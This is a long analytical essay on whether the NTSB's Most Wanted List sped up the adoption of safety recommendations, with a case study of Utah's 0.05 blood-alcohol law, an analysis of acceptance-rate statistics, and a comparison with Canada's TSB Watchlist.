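The NTSB was writing to state leaders before it had a Most Wanted List. In December 1985 it addressed *Safety Recommendation(s) H-85-49 and -50*, on drunk driving, to the governors and legislative leaders of all 50 states. Once the list existed, staff drafted testimony for state and local governments and held roundtables with industry and other campaigners, according to the NTSB's *Advocating for the MWL*. Local groups could also cite the list, as one did when it lobbied for ignition locks.

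NTSB staff sometimes testified in person. *Speeches and Testimony of Staff Members* lists appearances in Nebraska, Arkansas and Maryland within two weeks in early 2007. The NTSB had to defend existing laws as well as ask for new ones. In Nebraska, the bill under discussion would have repealed administrative licence revocation, which had been on the first Most Wanted List.

Title 18 of the U.S. Code restricts this kind of work. It forbids agencies to spend public money on influencing legislation unless Congress has expressly authorised it, and since 2002 the ban has covered state and local legislation too. The Justice Department has traditionally read the ban as aimed at paid campaigns that urge the public to contact legislators, rather than at officials who speak to legislators directly.

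Congress put a tighter limit on NHTSA in 1998, when motorcyclists' groups were objecting to its support for helmet laws. NHTSA may not spend money urging state legislators to vote for or against a particular pending bill. Its staff may still testify if a legislator or the state's executive invites them.

The NTSB had more freedom because the 1998 limit does not apply to it, and its own statute requires it to report to state and local authorities and to advocate measures that would prevent accidents. That probably authorises letters and testimony, though it would be a weaker defence for a paid advertising campaign against a state senator. The NTSB openly supported a bill before a Hawaii committee in *Senate Bill 160 Operating a Vehicle while Impaired/ .05 Blood Alcohol Concentration* (2023). But it generally needed a local legislator to introduce a bill before it could testify.

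### Fifty-one answers to one recommendation

The 2019–2020 list included 11 recommendations addressed to all 50 states and the District of Columbia, according to GAO. Together they called for 561 separate decisions. Each recommendation stayed open until every state had acted, so a large state could pass a law that saved hundreds of lives without adding to the number of closed recommendations.

The NTSB also recorded a separate status for each recommendation in each state, which it reported to governors in June 2022 (NTSB, 2022). Alabama, Alaska and Arizona all received "Open—Unacceptable Response" on the lower alcohol limit because they had not considered a bill. Counting these individual statuses would measure the NTSB's progress with the states better than counting whole recommendations.

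Even the status of an individual recommendation can overstate the NTSB's influence. In December 2012 the agency issued a recommendation to Alabama on ignition locks for convicted drink-drivers. It later closed the recommendation as acceptable, citing a law that the state had passed in 2011 and strengthened in 2018. Alabama had therefore done much of what the NTSB wanted before it received the recommendation.

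### How Utah adopted the 0.05 limit

In May 2013 the NTSB recommended that states lower the legal limit for drivers from 0.08 to 0.05 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood. The limit is a "per se" rule, meaning a driver who exceeds it commits an offence even without proof that alcohol affected their driving. *Evaluation of Utah's .05 BAC Per Se Law* (Thomas, Blomberg and colleagues, 2022) cites research that a driver at 0.05 is 38 percent more likely to crash than a sober one, and a driver at 0.08 is 169 percent more likely.

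The NTSB had few allies at first. Mothers Against Drunk Driving, the Auto Club and NHTSA did not endorse the proposal, according to ABC7's *Drunken driving*. The Washington Times (2013) reprinted a remark by an official of the association that represents state highway safety offices: "We don't see any state going to .05." The NTSB kept impaired driving on every list from then on and included the 0.05 limit in the Focused 46.

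Utah's law began in January 2016, when Norman Thurston, a Republican state representative looking for ideas, asked the highway patrol about its main safety problems. The local branch of the American Automobile Association (AAA) suggested that he contact the NTSB. The following year Bella Dinh-Zarr, the NTSB's vice-chair, testified for his bill in both chambers. The House passed it by 48 to 26 and the Senate by 17 to 12. The governor signed it in March 2017, and it took effect on December 30, 2018.

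The NTSB clearly helped, but it is harder to tell whether the list did. Thomas and colleagues published a timeline and selected testimony that refer to the NTSB's research and recommendation, not to the list. Thurston appears to have wanted an expert body with data, which the NTSB would have been even without the list.

The hospitality trade led the opposition. The American Beverage Institute told senators that a 120-pound woman could reach 0.05 with little more than one drink. Thurston replied to such claims that a 160-pound person would need about four and a half cans of Utah's weak beer in an hour to reach that level. After the bill passed, opponents ran an advertisement in Idaho and Nevada with the slogan "Utah: Come on Vacation, Leave on Probation".

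The institute's best argument was that the law would affect the wrong people. It said only about 1 percent of traffic deaths involved drivers between 0.05 and 0.08, while drivers at 0.15 or above accounted for over 77 percent of Utah's alcohol-related deaths. Dinh-Zarr answered that a lower limit discourages all drinkers from driving, including the heaviest. She estimated it would prevent 11 percent of fatal crashes nationwide, but admitted that this was a projection from other countries because "it's never been done in the United States".

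Jim Dabakis, a Democratic senator, asked why Utah should go first and add to its reputation for weirdness. Thurston said Utah probably wouldn't be first, because Hawaii and Washington State were likely to act before the law took effect.

### What happened to crashes in Utah

Thomas and colleagues evaluated the law for NHTSA. They used monthly records of all reported crashes in Utah from 2010 to 2019 and modelled the trend and seasonal pattern of the months before the law passed. They compared the model's projection with the records for the 21 months between passage and the effective date, and for the first 12 months the law was in force.

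| Measure | Between passage and effective date | First year in force |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes per mile driven | −11.5% | −9.6% |
| Injury crashes per mile driven | −10.9% | −10.8% |
| Share of crash drivers who tested positive for alcohol | −6.8% (not statistically significant) | −14.6% |
| Share of crash drivers at 0.05 or above | −22.7% | −22.5% |
| Share of crash drivers at 0.15 or above | −24.1% | −22.5% |

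The fall among drivers at 0.15 or above supports Dinh-Zarr's argument over the institute's. Some drivers may also have changed their behaviour early, since the press covered the law heavily when it passed and a quarter of drinkers surveyed in 2018 thought it was already in force.

But the estimated reduction in all crashes is implausibly large. Police suspected alcohol in fewer than 2 percent of drivers in crashes, so a drink-driving law could hardly have reduced all crashes by a tenth unless the police were missing most of the drivers who had been drinking. The actual crash rate was only about 3 percent lower in 2019 than in 2016. Most of the estimated reduction comes from the model's assumption that crashes would otherwise have kept rising.

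The alcohol measures have problems too. Utah had no recorded alcohol level for 97 percent of drivers in crashes, so a change in how often police tested drivers or reported the results could look like a change in drinking. The rate of crashes involving a driver at 0.05 or above had also dropped sharply in 2016, before the legislature acted, and was only slightly lower by 2019.

The evaluation found that deaths per mile driven fell by 18.3 percent in Utah between 2016 and 2019, compared with 5.9 percent in the rest of the country. The number of fatal crashes in Utah fell by 34, from 259 to 225. However, by the federal estimates in the evaluation's appendix, the number involving a driver who had drunk any alcohol fell only from about 53 to 46. Crashes without a drinking driver therefore account for roughly 27 of the 34, and the law is unlikely to explain that part of the decline.

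A longer study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) gives better evidence. Angela Eichelberger and Scott Tippetts, who had also worked on the NHTSA evaluation, examined four years of crashes under the law. They measured the share of crashes that involved alcohol, so that a general fall in crashes would not be mistaken for an effect of the law. They also counted drivers who refused a test and results that police added later. According to IIHS's *Utah's stricter alcohol limit linked to lasting drop in alcohol-related crashes* (2026), the share fell by nearly 9 percent after the law took effect. Compared with Arizona, Colorado and Idaho, where it rose, Utah's share fell by 12 to 21 percent.

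The pandemic complicates this result because drink-driving increased across the country in 2020. The researchers adjusted for this, and when they left out the pandemic years, the fall was larger but no longer statistically significant. The difference from the neighbouring states stayed about the same. The death counts are less encouraging. *JUNE 2024 Report on Utahs 0.05 BAC Law* (2024) lists 27 alcohol-related deaths in Utah in 2019, 67 in 2022 and 47 in 2023. Those numbers are small and the pandemic affected them, but they are a good reason not to judge the law by its first year.

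Together, the studies suggest that the law reduced alcohol-related crashes by about a tenth. The effect could differ elsewhere, because many people in Utah abstain from alcohol for religious reasons.

The harms that opponents predicted did not appear in the first year. Police made 8,512 arrests for exceeding the alcohol limit in 2019, compared with 8,828 in 2016. Alcohol sales, restaurant tax revenue and visitor numbers kept growing.

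Even so, no other state had followed Utah by late October 2026, more than 13 years after the NTSB's recommendation. The two states that Thurston expected to go first were still considering bills long after the list ended. The NTSB testified to a Washington State committee in January 2025 (*On SB 5067*) and made the same case in Hawaii a month later.

### Booster seats and motorcycle helmets

A booster seat raises a child who has outgrown a child seat so that an adult belt fits properly. The NTSB began asking states to require them in 1996, and child safety was on the list from 1999. Washington and California passed the first such laws in 2000, and by 2010, 47 states had one. Arizona followed in 2012 and Florida in 2014, which left only South Dakota. Some of the laws set an age limit below the eight years the NTSB wanted, but the states adopted few of its other requests as widely in so little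 time.

The NTSB counts state laws on booster seats, drunk boating and boater education among the list's achievements. Many other groups, including children's hospitals and bereaved parents, also campaigned for booster seats, so the NTSB's share of the credit is uncertain.

Motorcycle helmet laws, by contrast, became weaker. The NTSB added motorcycle safety to the list in November 2010, replacing recreational boating, and wanted every state to require helmets for all riders. Twenty states already did. Michigan dropped its requirement for most adults in 2012, followed by Missouri in 2020 and Nebraska in 2024, and no state added a requirement for all riders. The NTSB kept motorcycle safety on the list in 2011–2012, then dropped it as a heading.

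Booster-seat laws were easier to pass than helmet laws, even though helmets clearly prevent deaths and the case for them is at least as strong. Nearly every state already had a child-seat law that it could extend to older children, the seats are cheap, and hardly anyone campaigns against requiring them. Helmet laws restrict adults who mainly endanger themselves, and riders have organised against them in state capitols for decades.

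The 0.05 limit is more like helmet laws. It restricts adults, and it has an organised opponent with money at stake. Supporters can at least argue that drunk drivers kill other people, which may be why one state adopted it.

### What federal money did

Congress cannot order states to pass laws, but it can attach conditions to the money it gives them. Motorcycle helmet laws are the clearest test of this approach. Under a 1966 law, states without a helmet requirement risked losing federal highway money, and by 1975, 47 states had one. Congress removed the penalty in 1976, and within a few years about half the states had repealed or weakened their laws, although the evidence for helmets had not changed.

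The 0.08 alcohol limit spread similarly. The NTSB recommended it in 1982, according to Streetsblog USA's *NTSB states should have tougher drunk driving rules* (2013), and Utah became the first state to adopt it the next year. By 2000, fewer than 20 states had followed. Congress first offered $500 million to states that adopted the limit, but only a few responded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Alarmed by deaths, regulators urge states to lower drunk driving limit* (2013). In 2000, Congress decided to withhold highway money from states that had not adopted the limit, and all 50 had done so by 2004.

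Penalties achieved in four years what advocacy and grants had not achieved in 18. Support for 0.08 from Mothers Against Drunk Driving also influenced the states, as did studies that found fewer alcohol-related crashes in states that adopted the limit early. But both influences existed before 2000, and they don't explain why the remaining states then acted so quickly.

A penalty isn't always necessary to get states to act. Many had already passed booster seat laws when Congress began offering small grants for them in 2005. Advocacy and the example of other states may be enough when nobody organises against a measure. When an industry or a determined group of voters resists, the NTSB has helped most by giving Congress a specific standard to attach to federal funding.

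Congress has attached no such penalty to the 0.05 limit, and opponents have used this against it. The Utah Restaurant Association told senators that if 0.05 were a sound solution, the federal government would already be withholding money from states without it. In an open recommendation listed on its *Lower the Blood Alcohol Limit for Drivers* page, the NTSB asks NHTSA to seek authority for incentive grants; it has not asked for a penalty. Incentive grants persuaded only a few states to adopt 0.08.

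## Whether listed recommendations were adopted more often or sooner

In every campaign described so far, the list was one of several pressures, so counting what happened to all the listed recommendations might give a clearer answer than any single case. News21 journalists, who made the fullest public count, found that the Board had listed 298 recommendations between 1990 and September 2010 and had closed 232 of them. It closed about 162 acceptably, which is 70 percent of the closed recommendations and 54 percent of all those listed.

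The NTSB's acceptance rate for all its recommendations was about 82 percent throughout those years, much higher than the figure for listed ones, but the two figures measure different things. Most of the gap disappears when both groups are measured the same way. The remaining gap can't show whether listing helped, because the Board tended to list recommendations that were already having trouble getting adopted.

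### What the 82 percent measures

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) gives a rate for every year from 1988 to 2008. It was 81.2 percent in 1990, when the list began, and 82.2 percent in 2008. The 1996 rate, 82.1 percent, matches the one the NTSB's *1996 Annual Report* gives for all recommendations "issued through the end of 1996." Each year's rate therefore covers everything the NTSB had recommended since it opened in 1967, not just that year's recommendations.

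The list could hardly change a running total this large. The NTSB had issued 12,916 recommendations by January 2009, according to its *Safety Recommendations Issued by Mode* (2009), and the 298 listed ones are about 2 percent of that. Even if listing had raised their acceptance rate by 30 percentage points, a very large effect, the overall rate would have risen by only about 0.7 points. The overall rate did rise that much between 2002 and 2005, from 81.6 to 82.3 percent, but staff were clearing out old files at the time, and moving about 80 recommendations from unacceptable to acceptable would have been enough to produce the increase.

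People have also described the 82 percent in ways that cannot all be right. In the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 109-1145*, the opening statement put the share that regulators and industry had "adopted" at more than 82 percent, and the NTSB made the same claim in its 1996 report. GAO gave 82 percent in 2020 as the share closed. A table in the 1996 report settles the matter, at least for that year. Combining some of its categories gives these totals:

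| Status at the end of 1996 | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Closed as acceptable | 6,584 |
| Closed as unacceptable | 1,463 |
| Closed as superseded, reconsidered or no longer applicable | 812 |
| Open with an acceptable response | 745 |
| Open with an unacceptable response | 141 |
| Open and awaiting a response or an evaluation | 549 |
| **Total** | **10,294** |

The NTSB had closed 86 percent of its recommendations, and recipients had adopted 64 percent. The acceptance rate reaches 82 percent only if it leaves out the 812 recommendations that the NTSB closed for other reasons and the 549 it had not yet judged, and counts the 745 open recommendations with acceptable responses as successes. The NTSB's rate therefore seems to include promises as well as finished work. Leaving out the promises lowers the 1996 rate only to 81.8 percent, but they could matter much more for a small group of slow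 recommendations, because a recipient can go on promising for years.

### Comparing like with like

News21's 70 percent is a share of all closed recommendations, including any that the NTSB had superseded or reconsidered. By the same measure, the 1996 figure for all recommendations was 74 percent. This narrows the gap between listed recommendations and the rest from twelve points to four, and ten more acceptable closures would have removed it.

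The gap in adoption is wider, at 54 percent for listed recommendations against 64 percent for all recommendations. Part of the reason is that 22 percent of the listed recommendations were still open when News21 counted them, compared with 14 percent of all recommendations in 1996. If recipients adopted all 66 of the open ones, the listed share would rise to 77 percent. News21 concluded that public pressure on agencies works "most of the time". More than half of the listed recommendations were adopted, but some of them would have been adopted without the list.

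GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1996) examined what the FAA had done about 256 important recommendations from GAO itself, the NTSB and the Department of Transportation's Inspector General. The FAA had implemented 64 percent of them by October 1995. The 29 from the NTSB were all the aviation recommendations on its Most Wanted lists from 1990 to 1994. The FAA had implemented 17 of these, or 59 percent. The NTSB had closed five as unacceptable, and seven were still open.

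*Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations Through Content and Sentiment* (Roggow, 2025) covers all 187 aviation recommendations that the NTSB issued from 2015 to 2019, whether or not they related to the list. By the end of January 2025, the NTSB had closed 118 of them, 80 acceptably.

| Group | Adopted, as a share of the whole group | Acceptable, as a share of those closed |
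|---|---|---|
| All NTSB recommendations, at the end of 1996 | 64% | 74% |
| Listed recommendations, in September 2010 | 54% | 70% |
| Listed aviation recommendations, in October 1995 | 59% | 77% |
| All aviation recommendations from 2015–2019, in January 2025 | 43% | 68% |

Up to 1996, listed recommendations were adopted less often than NTSB recommendations as a whole, at 54 percent against 82. Two decades later, listed aviation recommendations were adopted more often than aviation recommendations as a whole. The comparisons cover different periods and types of transport, so neither is strong evidence of the list's effect. Together, they do suggest that listed recommendations did not fail as badly as the earlier figures imply.

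The 1996 audit also found that, over the same few years, the FAA had implemented 61 percent of GAO's own recommendations and 69 percent of the Inspector General's. Its rate for the listed NTSB recommendations was slightly lower, despite the publicity they received. The listed ones had also had more time, since the Board had added all 29 to the list by 1992. The other two bodies' recommendations ran to the end of 1994, and the FAA had implemented only about a quarter of the newest of those. However, auditors' recommendations are often about an agency's management, which the agency can change more easily than the equipment on an airliner.

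The FAA agreed with 28 of the 29 listed recommendations, according to GAO. It more often had trouble carrying them out than agreeing to them, and publicity may be less useful once an agency has agreed.

### How long adoption took

Time to adoption is harder to measure than adoption itself, because an average can include only recommendations that have been implemented. In its 1996 report, the NTSB said that a recommendation typically took 1,080 days, or about three years, to implement, and an urgent one took 270. For recommendations both issued and implemented from 1990 to 1996, the average was only 505 days. That average leaves out slower recommendations that were still unfinished. A recommendation issued in 1995, for example, could be included only if the recipient implemented it within two years. The lower average therefore doesn't show that the list, which began in 1990, doubled the speed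 of adoption.

Roggow's mean of 1,381 days from issue to closure has the same problem. It covers the 118 closed recommendations, acceptable or not, and leaves out the 69 still open, all of which had been open for at least 1,858 days. Even if the NTSB had closed all 69 on the day Roggow's data ended, the mean for all 187 would have been more than 1,550 days. The median, which is more informative here, was more than 1,766 days, or nearly five years, because only about 79 of the 187 had closed by then. Roggow did not separate recommendations connected with the list from the others, so the study provides a baseline but does not test the effect of listing.

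The 1996 audit has better information on the speed of listed recommendations. At the time, the NTSB wanted most of them finished within two years and a few within five. Of the 17 that the FAA implemented, six met these goals and the other 11 were late by an average of 2.1 years. The 12 that the FAA had not implemented were all overdue too. Listing evidently didn't make the FAA prompt, but ten of the 29 were older recommendations, some dating back to 1986, so part of the delay came before there was a list.

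The auditors could not compare most of the 29 recommendations with the FAA's own plans because the FAA had often given no timetable. Its first reply lacked the timetable required by law for 24 of them, and for 21 there was none anywhere in the correspondence. FAA officials said they kept internal target dates, but these were of little use to Congress or the public in holding the agency to a schedule.

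Figures for the later lists cover much shorter periods. GAO reported that by January 2020, nearly a year after the 2019–2020 list came out, the NTSB had closed 35 of the list's 268 recommendations (13 percent). Those 35 included at least one failure. Werfelman reported that a year after the Board adopted the 2021–2022 list, the NTSB had closed eight of its 175 recommendations (about 5 percent), none of which concerned aviation.

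The 13 percent can be compared with the rate at which the NTSB closes recommendations in general. It issued about 940 from 2014 to 2018, or nearly 190 a year. If the number open stayed at around 1,200, it must have closed about 190 a year too, or 16 percent of those open. The 2019 figure is close to that rate, and the 2021 figure is far below it. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the list, because the 16 percent includes new and easy recommendations that recipients settle quickly. Still, neither list's recommendations closed unusually fast in its first year.

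### The original eighteen issues

The NTSB recorded removal dates for most of the 18 headings on its 1990 list. The table shows those dates, the reasons the agency gave in its announcements and annual reports, and later changes to the list.

| Issue in September 1990 | Left the list | Time on it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance abuse by pilots | July 1991 | 10 months | None recorded |
| Ground proximity warnings in commuter aircraft | May 1992 | 1 year 8 months | None recorded |
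| Adjustable seat belt anchorages | April 1993 | 2 years 7 months | None recorded |
| Passenger vessels | May 1994 | 3 years 8 months | None recorded, but an entry on small passenger vessels began that month |
| Fatigue tests on aircraft structures | May 1995 | 4 years 8 months | None recorded |
| Airliner brakes | May 1995 | 4 years 8 months | None recorded |
| Uniform drug and alcohol testing | April 1996 | 5 years 7 months | Industry adopted uniform procedures |
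| Railroad tank cars | May 1997 | 6 years 8 months | Regulators were changing the rules |
| Suspension of drunk drivers' licences | May 1998 | 7 years 8 months | 40 states had passed laws |
| Mid-air collision alerts | May 1998 | 7 years 8 months | More than 60 airport terminals had new software |
| Fishing vessels | May 1998 | 7 years 8 months | Accident and death rates had fallen |
| School buses | May 1998 | 7 years 8 months | Fire safety, exits and design had improved |
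| Heavy trucks | May 1998 | 7 years 8 months | Checks on drivers' records and health were stricter |
| Pipeline shut-off valves | May 2002 | 11 years 8 months | None recorded; it had become an entry on excavation damage in 1997 |
| Automatic train control | October 2008 | 18 years 1 month | None recorded, but Congress ordered it that month |
| Drunk boating, later all recreational boating | November 2010 | 20 years 2 months | Motorcycle safety replaced it |
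| Runway incursions | Still listed in February 2010 | More than 19 years | – |
| Human fatigue | Still listed in June 2011 | More than 20 years | – |

The median stay on the list was seven years and eight months. The Board removed five of the original issues at that point, when it shortened the list to ten, so the length of their stay partly reflects its wish for a shorter list. NTSB (1998) called the removals "safety victories", but mostly described progress on each issue and said staff would keep monitoring the recommendations until recipients finished the work.

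The Board declared several of these successes too early. Trucks returned to the list in 2000, school buses in 2004 and fishing vessels in 2021. The Board removed train control in 2008, when the railroads had barely started installing it, and later put it back. The pipeline entry stayed on the list for nearly 12 years only because the Board changed its subject from valves that limit leaks to careless digging that causes them.

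Runway incursions and fatigue, the two issues that stayed on the list longest, are risks that no single rule can eliminate. METRO Magazine's *NTSB releases latest 'Most Wanted List'* (2011) reported that fatigue was among the first ten issues in the new format. Fatigue was also on the 2019–2020 list, even though Congress had by then changed train crews' hours, which was a major success. A long stay on the list could mean that recipients had ignored the Board or that the Board kept finding new things to ask for.

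The NTSB could also remove an issue because the recipient had refused to adopt the recommendation, as it did with locomotive voice recorders in 2004. Time on the list therefore doesn't measure time to adoption, and a removal is not necessarily a success.

Even when the NTSB closes a recommendation as acceptable, nothing may have changed in the places where accidents happen. In 1991 the NTSB recommended that the FAA improve its standards for airport markings and lighting in poor visibility. The FAA issued new standards that gave airports until January 1995 to prepare plans for such conditions, and the NTSB closed the recommendation as acceptable in 1993. When GAO checked in July 1996, only 19 of the 77 airports that needed a plan had an approved one, and 23 had not formed a group to write one.

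The auditors found unfinished work on four of five runway recommendations that the NTSB had closed as implemented. Five is a small number, and the FAA had done what the NTSB asked on airport markings. But all five were on the Most Wanted List, and the NTSB said it followed up on listed recommendations more intensively than usual. GAO asked the FAA to keep checking critical recommendations in the field, and the Department of Transportation replied that it lacked the staff to do this for all of them.

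### Why the totals cannot show cause

When choosing recommendations for the list, the Board gave what the NTSB called "strong regard" to those that recipients had neglected for an unusually long time. Every listed recommendation was still open when the Board chose it, so the easiest ones, which recipients had already adopted, could not be listed. Comparing the list with everything the NTSB has ever recommended therefore tends to make the list look less effective than it is.

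Suppose the NTSB has issued 1,000 recommendations, of which 800 are easy to adopt and 200 are hard. Without listing, recipients would adopt 90 percent of the easy ones and 30 percent of the hard ones. The Board lists 100 of the hard ones, which doubles their chance of adoption to 60 percent.

| Group | Recommendations | Adopted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, unlisted | 800 | 720 | 90% |
| Hard, unlisted | 100 | 30 | 30% |
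| All unlisted | 900 | 750 | 83% |
| Hard, listed | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The list produced 30 extra adoptions, even though only 60 percent of listed recommendations were adopted, compared with 83 percent of the others. Those percentages alone could wrongly suggest that the list should be abolished. Listed recommendations should be compared with the hard ones that the Board left off, but none of the published figures separate those out.

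These numbers are invented, but the real ones would look much the same if listing had no effect and the Board had chosen recommendations that already had a 60 percent chance of adoption. If listing doubled the chance of adoption, the 298 recommendations that News21 counted would have had only about a 27 percent chance without it, half the share adopted by 2010. That is possible for recommendations that had been stalled for years, but nobody has shown it.

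Selection could also make the list look more effective than it was. If the Board chose issues that agencies were already resolving, the list would have an excellent record even if it had no influence. The Board sometimes favoured issues with a good chance of success, as in its formula for the 2019–2020 list. It listed commuter airline safety in May 1995 and removed it a year later, because small airlines now had to meet the stricter rules that applied to large ones. A regulator can seldom write rules on that scale within a year, so the FAA had probably made substantial progress on them before the Board listed the issue.

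Recommendations were often listed at about the same time as other pressures to adopt them arose. In 1988, after a fire in an airliner's cargo hold, the NTSB asked the FAA to require fire and smoke detection in holds of that type. The FAA began writing a rule but never finished it. In May 1996, a cargo fire brought down ValuJet Flight 592 in Florida and killed all 110 people aboard. The Board put cargo fires on the list in May 1997, and the FAA issued a rule for 3,700 aircraft in March 1998.

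Measured from the listing, the cargo rule was one of the list's fastest successes, since the FAA adopted it in ten months after failing to do so for nine years. Jim Hall, then the NTSB's Chairman, said he was convinced that the list had improved safety, and his agency cited the rule as an example. But the NTSB also credited the attention that followed the ValuJet crash. The crash was probably more important than the listing, because it led the Board to list the issue and gave the FAA a strong reason to act.

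Changes inside the NTSB also make it hard to isolate the list's effect. The NTSB says that in 1997 it moved six specialists into full-time work on recommendations, whether or not they were listed. Recipients implemented 277 recommendations that year, and 26 states passed laws the Board wanted. If adoption rose after 1997, the extra staff may have been responsible. The agency also gave its allies in the states part of the credit for the new laws.

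### Studies that could give an answer

No published study appears to test whether listing a recommendation affected whether or when it was adopted. Roggow describes research on the list's content as scarce. The lack of research is surprising for a programme that ran for 33 years, particularly since the NTSB has made much of the necessary data public. An older version of its database let users filter recommendations by list membership, issue date and closing date. The current version has ready-made searches for recommendations connected with the list, according to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations Data Field Descriptions*.

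The simplest design would match each listed recommendation with an unlisted one that went to the same recipient and asked for the same kind of action, such as a new rule or a change in training. The two should also be about the same age and have the same status on the day of the listing. A researcher would then follow both from that day. Counting time from the day the NTSB issued them would be a serious error, because a recommendation may have waited ten years to be listed, and those years would count against the list.

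Matching would work best for 1990 to 2010, before the Board switched from listing specific recommendations to listing broad issues. But it can't account for everything the Board members knew. If they listed a recommendation because a sympathetic official had just taken over an agency, the agency might adopt it because of that official rather than the listing, and the database wouldn't record the reason.

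A second approach would compare how often recipients took a significant step on each recommendation in the years before and after it was listed. The first list suits this test because the Board listed 18 issues at once in September 1990, several of them years old, so no single crash can explain all the choices. If agencies had suddenly begun proposing rules on those issues in 1991, but not on comparable unlisted ones, the list would be the most likely reason.

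The researcher would have to read the letters to learn when a recipient acted, because the closing date can come much later. In one urgent case Roggow studied, the NTSB asked the FAA to ban certain open-door passenger flights that used harnesses people could not release quickly. The FAA did so within three days, but the NTSB closed the recommendation after 129 days. Roggow also found that the database's marker for rulemaking was sometimes wrong, even where the letters showed that the agency had proposed a rule.

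The NTSB could have run a much better test itself. When it chose the Focused 46 in 2019, it could have listed 92 suitable recommendations and picked half at random for special attention. At the pace of the Focused 46's first year, roughly 12 of the unpicked half would have closed in two years. If 24 of the picked half had closed in that time, chance alone would be an unlikely explanation for the difference. The Board might have disliked choosing recommendations at random for a safety campaign, but it had to leave out most of its open recommendations anyway.

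The NTSB retired the list at the end of 2023, which allows another test of its effect. If the list had been speeding up adoption, progress on the last list's recommendations should have slowed after 2023, compared with other open recommendations to the same recipients. In April 2022, 167 of the last list's recommendations were still open. At the rates of the last two lists, between 5 and 13 percent a year, the NTSB would close only about 8 to 22 of them annually, so a researcher would need several years of data to notice even a large slowdown.

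The result might still be hard to interpret. The 2025 collision near Washington drew the FAA's attention to some recommendations and perhaps away from others, and a new administration has changed how the whole department makes rules. The NTSB also still campaigns for many of the same improvements. If adoption did not slow down after 2023, the list may have had no effect, or the advocacy that replaced it may be just as effective.

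## Similar lists kept by other safety boards

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB), the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) and New Zealand's Transport Accident Investigation Commission (TAIC) also investigate accidents but cannot order changes, and they have published lists like the NTSB's. The TSB's list is the best documented of the three. The TSB states what must happen before an issue can leave the list, which the NTSB rarely did, and it openly criticises the regulator. Even so, Canada has been slow to adopt the most expensive improvements on the list.

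### Canada's Watchlist

The Transportation Safety Board of Canada (TSB) investigates air, marine, rail and pipeline accidents, but not road crashes. In 1995 its rail staff listed ten recurring problems, such as runaway cars and undetected track defects. Johnston (2013) explains in *Lessons Learned from TSB Rail Investigations* that the TSB did not use this list to press the regulator or the railways for improvements. Many of the same problems were still turning up in its investigations 18 years later.

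The TSB launched a public list, the Watchlist, in 2010. Johnston, a TSB manager, gives the criteria for adding and removing issues. To add an issue, the Board must have support from its own investigations or data, the risk must be high, and there must be evidence that others have done too little. To remove one, the Board looks for significant action, a low remaining risk, and a rating of "Fully Satisfactory" on the related recommendations, which is the TSB's highest rating and closes a recommendation.

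The Board also sets conditions for removing particular issues from its list. Kathleen Fox, then its chair, told a parliamentary committee that it had set two for the transport of flammable liquids by rail, according to openparliament.ca. Railways had to analyse and manage the risks, and the weakest tank cars had to go out of use sooner. The Board removed the issue once the railways and the regulator had met both conditions.

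Federal ministers must reply to a TSB recommendation within 90 days, the same limit US law sets for the Secretary of Transportation, but they can refuse to adopt it. The TSB wants stability assessments for all small commercial fishing vessels, but Transport Canada, the federal regulator, has said it doesn't intend to require them. The Board rated that reply Unsatisfactory (TSB, 2026). Yoan Marier, the current chair, said in The Safety Mag's *Transportation Safety Board flags 78 outstanding recommendations* that the department had sometimes refused a change and then agreed to it a couple of years later.

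The Board has removed issues too early despite its published criteria. In 2012 it removed three of the four original rail issues, including railways' safety management systems, where it judged the remaining risk to be low. Two years later it recommended that Transport Canada audit those systems in more depth and more often, and the current list again covers safety management on railways. The Board also removed locomotive data recorders while the two largest railways were still working to fit new ones to about 65 percent of their locomotives.

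The latest edition came out on October 15, 2025. According to TSB (2025), it has seven issues:

- commercial fishing safety
- runway overruns
- runway incursions
- missed railway signals
- fatigue
- safety management
- Transport Canada's own surveillance of operators

Substance use is an eighth, "emerging" issue. Runway overruns have been on the list since 2010. Runway incursions rose from 539 in 2018 to 639 in 2024, although few were high-risk.

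The TSB used to revise its list every two or three years, but now it can add or remove an issue at any time. This means it has kept its list while gaining the flexibility that the NTSB wanted in 2023.

### Runaway trains, listed in 2020 and removed in 2025

In 2013 a runaway train carrying crude oil derailed in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, killing 47 people and destroying the town centre. Transport Canada and the railways then tightened the rules for securing parked trains. But uncontrolled movements of rail equipment rose from 37 in 2010 to 78 in 2019, according to the TSB's *Unplanned/uncontrolled movement of rail equipment* (2022).

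Much of the increase came from switching without air, in which crews sort cars in a yard using only the locomotive's brakes. In December 2017, runaway cars crushed a foreman in Melville, Saskatchewan, as he tried to stop them with a hand brake. In June 2020 the TSB recommended that Transport Canada work with railways and unions to find the causes of such accidents and reduce their number.

Transport Canada agreed, and on September 29, 2020, it ordered the railways to write new switching rules. The Board added uncontrolled movements to the Watchlist a month later, so the listing can't have prompted the order. The new rules, which took effect in October 2021, specify when crews must use air brakes, how they must secure standing cars, and how fast they may move cars with a remote-controlled locomotive.

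To remove the issue from the list, Transport Canada, the railways and the unions had to put physical and administrative defences in place, and the number of uncontrolled movements had to trend downward. In December 2022 Transport Canada told the Board that the year's total was on track to be the lowest since 2010. The final count was 52, slightly more than in either of the previous two years, and the number during switching without air had risen from 16 to 23. The Board also thought that the pandemic might explain part of the earlier fall. It kept the issue on the list, with a clear basis in its published condition and its own accident records.

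The TSB closed a related recommendation on brake maintenance in March 2024. In its June 2025 annual assessment, it announced that it had also closed the recommendation on switching, citing a fall in uncontrolled movements during switching (TSB, 2025). It removed the issue from the Watchlist that October, though the announcement gave no yearly figures. A recommendation for a schedule to fit freight cars with automatic parking brakes was still open, and in March 2026 the TSB rated the response to it only "Satisfactory in Part". The TSB was therefore willing to remove an issue before regulators had met every related recommendation.

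The listing may have helped keep Transport Canada working on the problem after its first order. The Melville death and the recommendation that followed explain the order itself better than the listing does.

### Missed signals, listed since 2012

In February 2012 a passenger train near Burlington, Ontario, entered a crossover between tracks at about 67 miles per hour, where the limit was 15. Three crew members died and 45 other people were injured. The signals worked, but the crew probably misread them. The TSB had asked for additional defences against this kind of mistake in 2001, and the industry had responded mainly with more rules and procedures.

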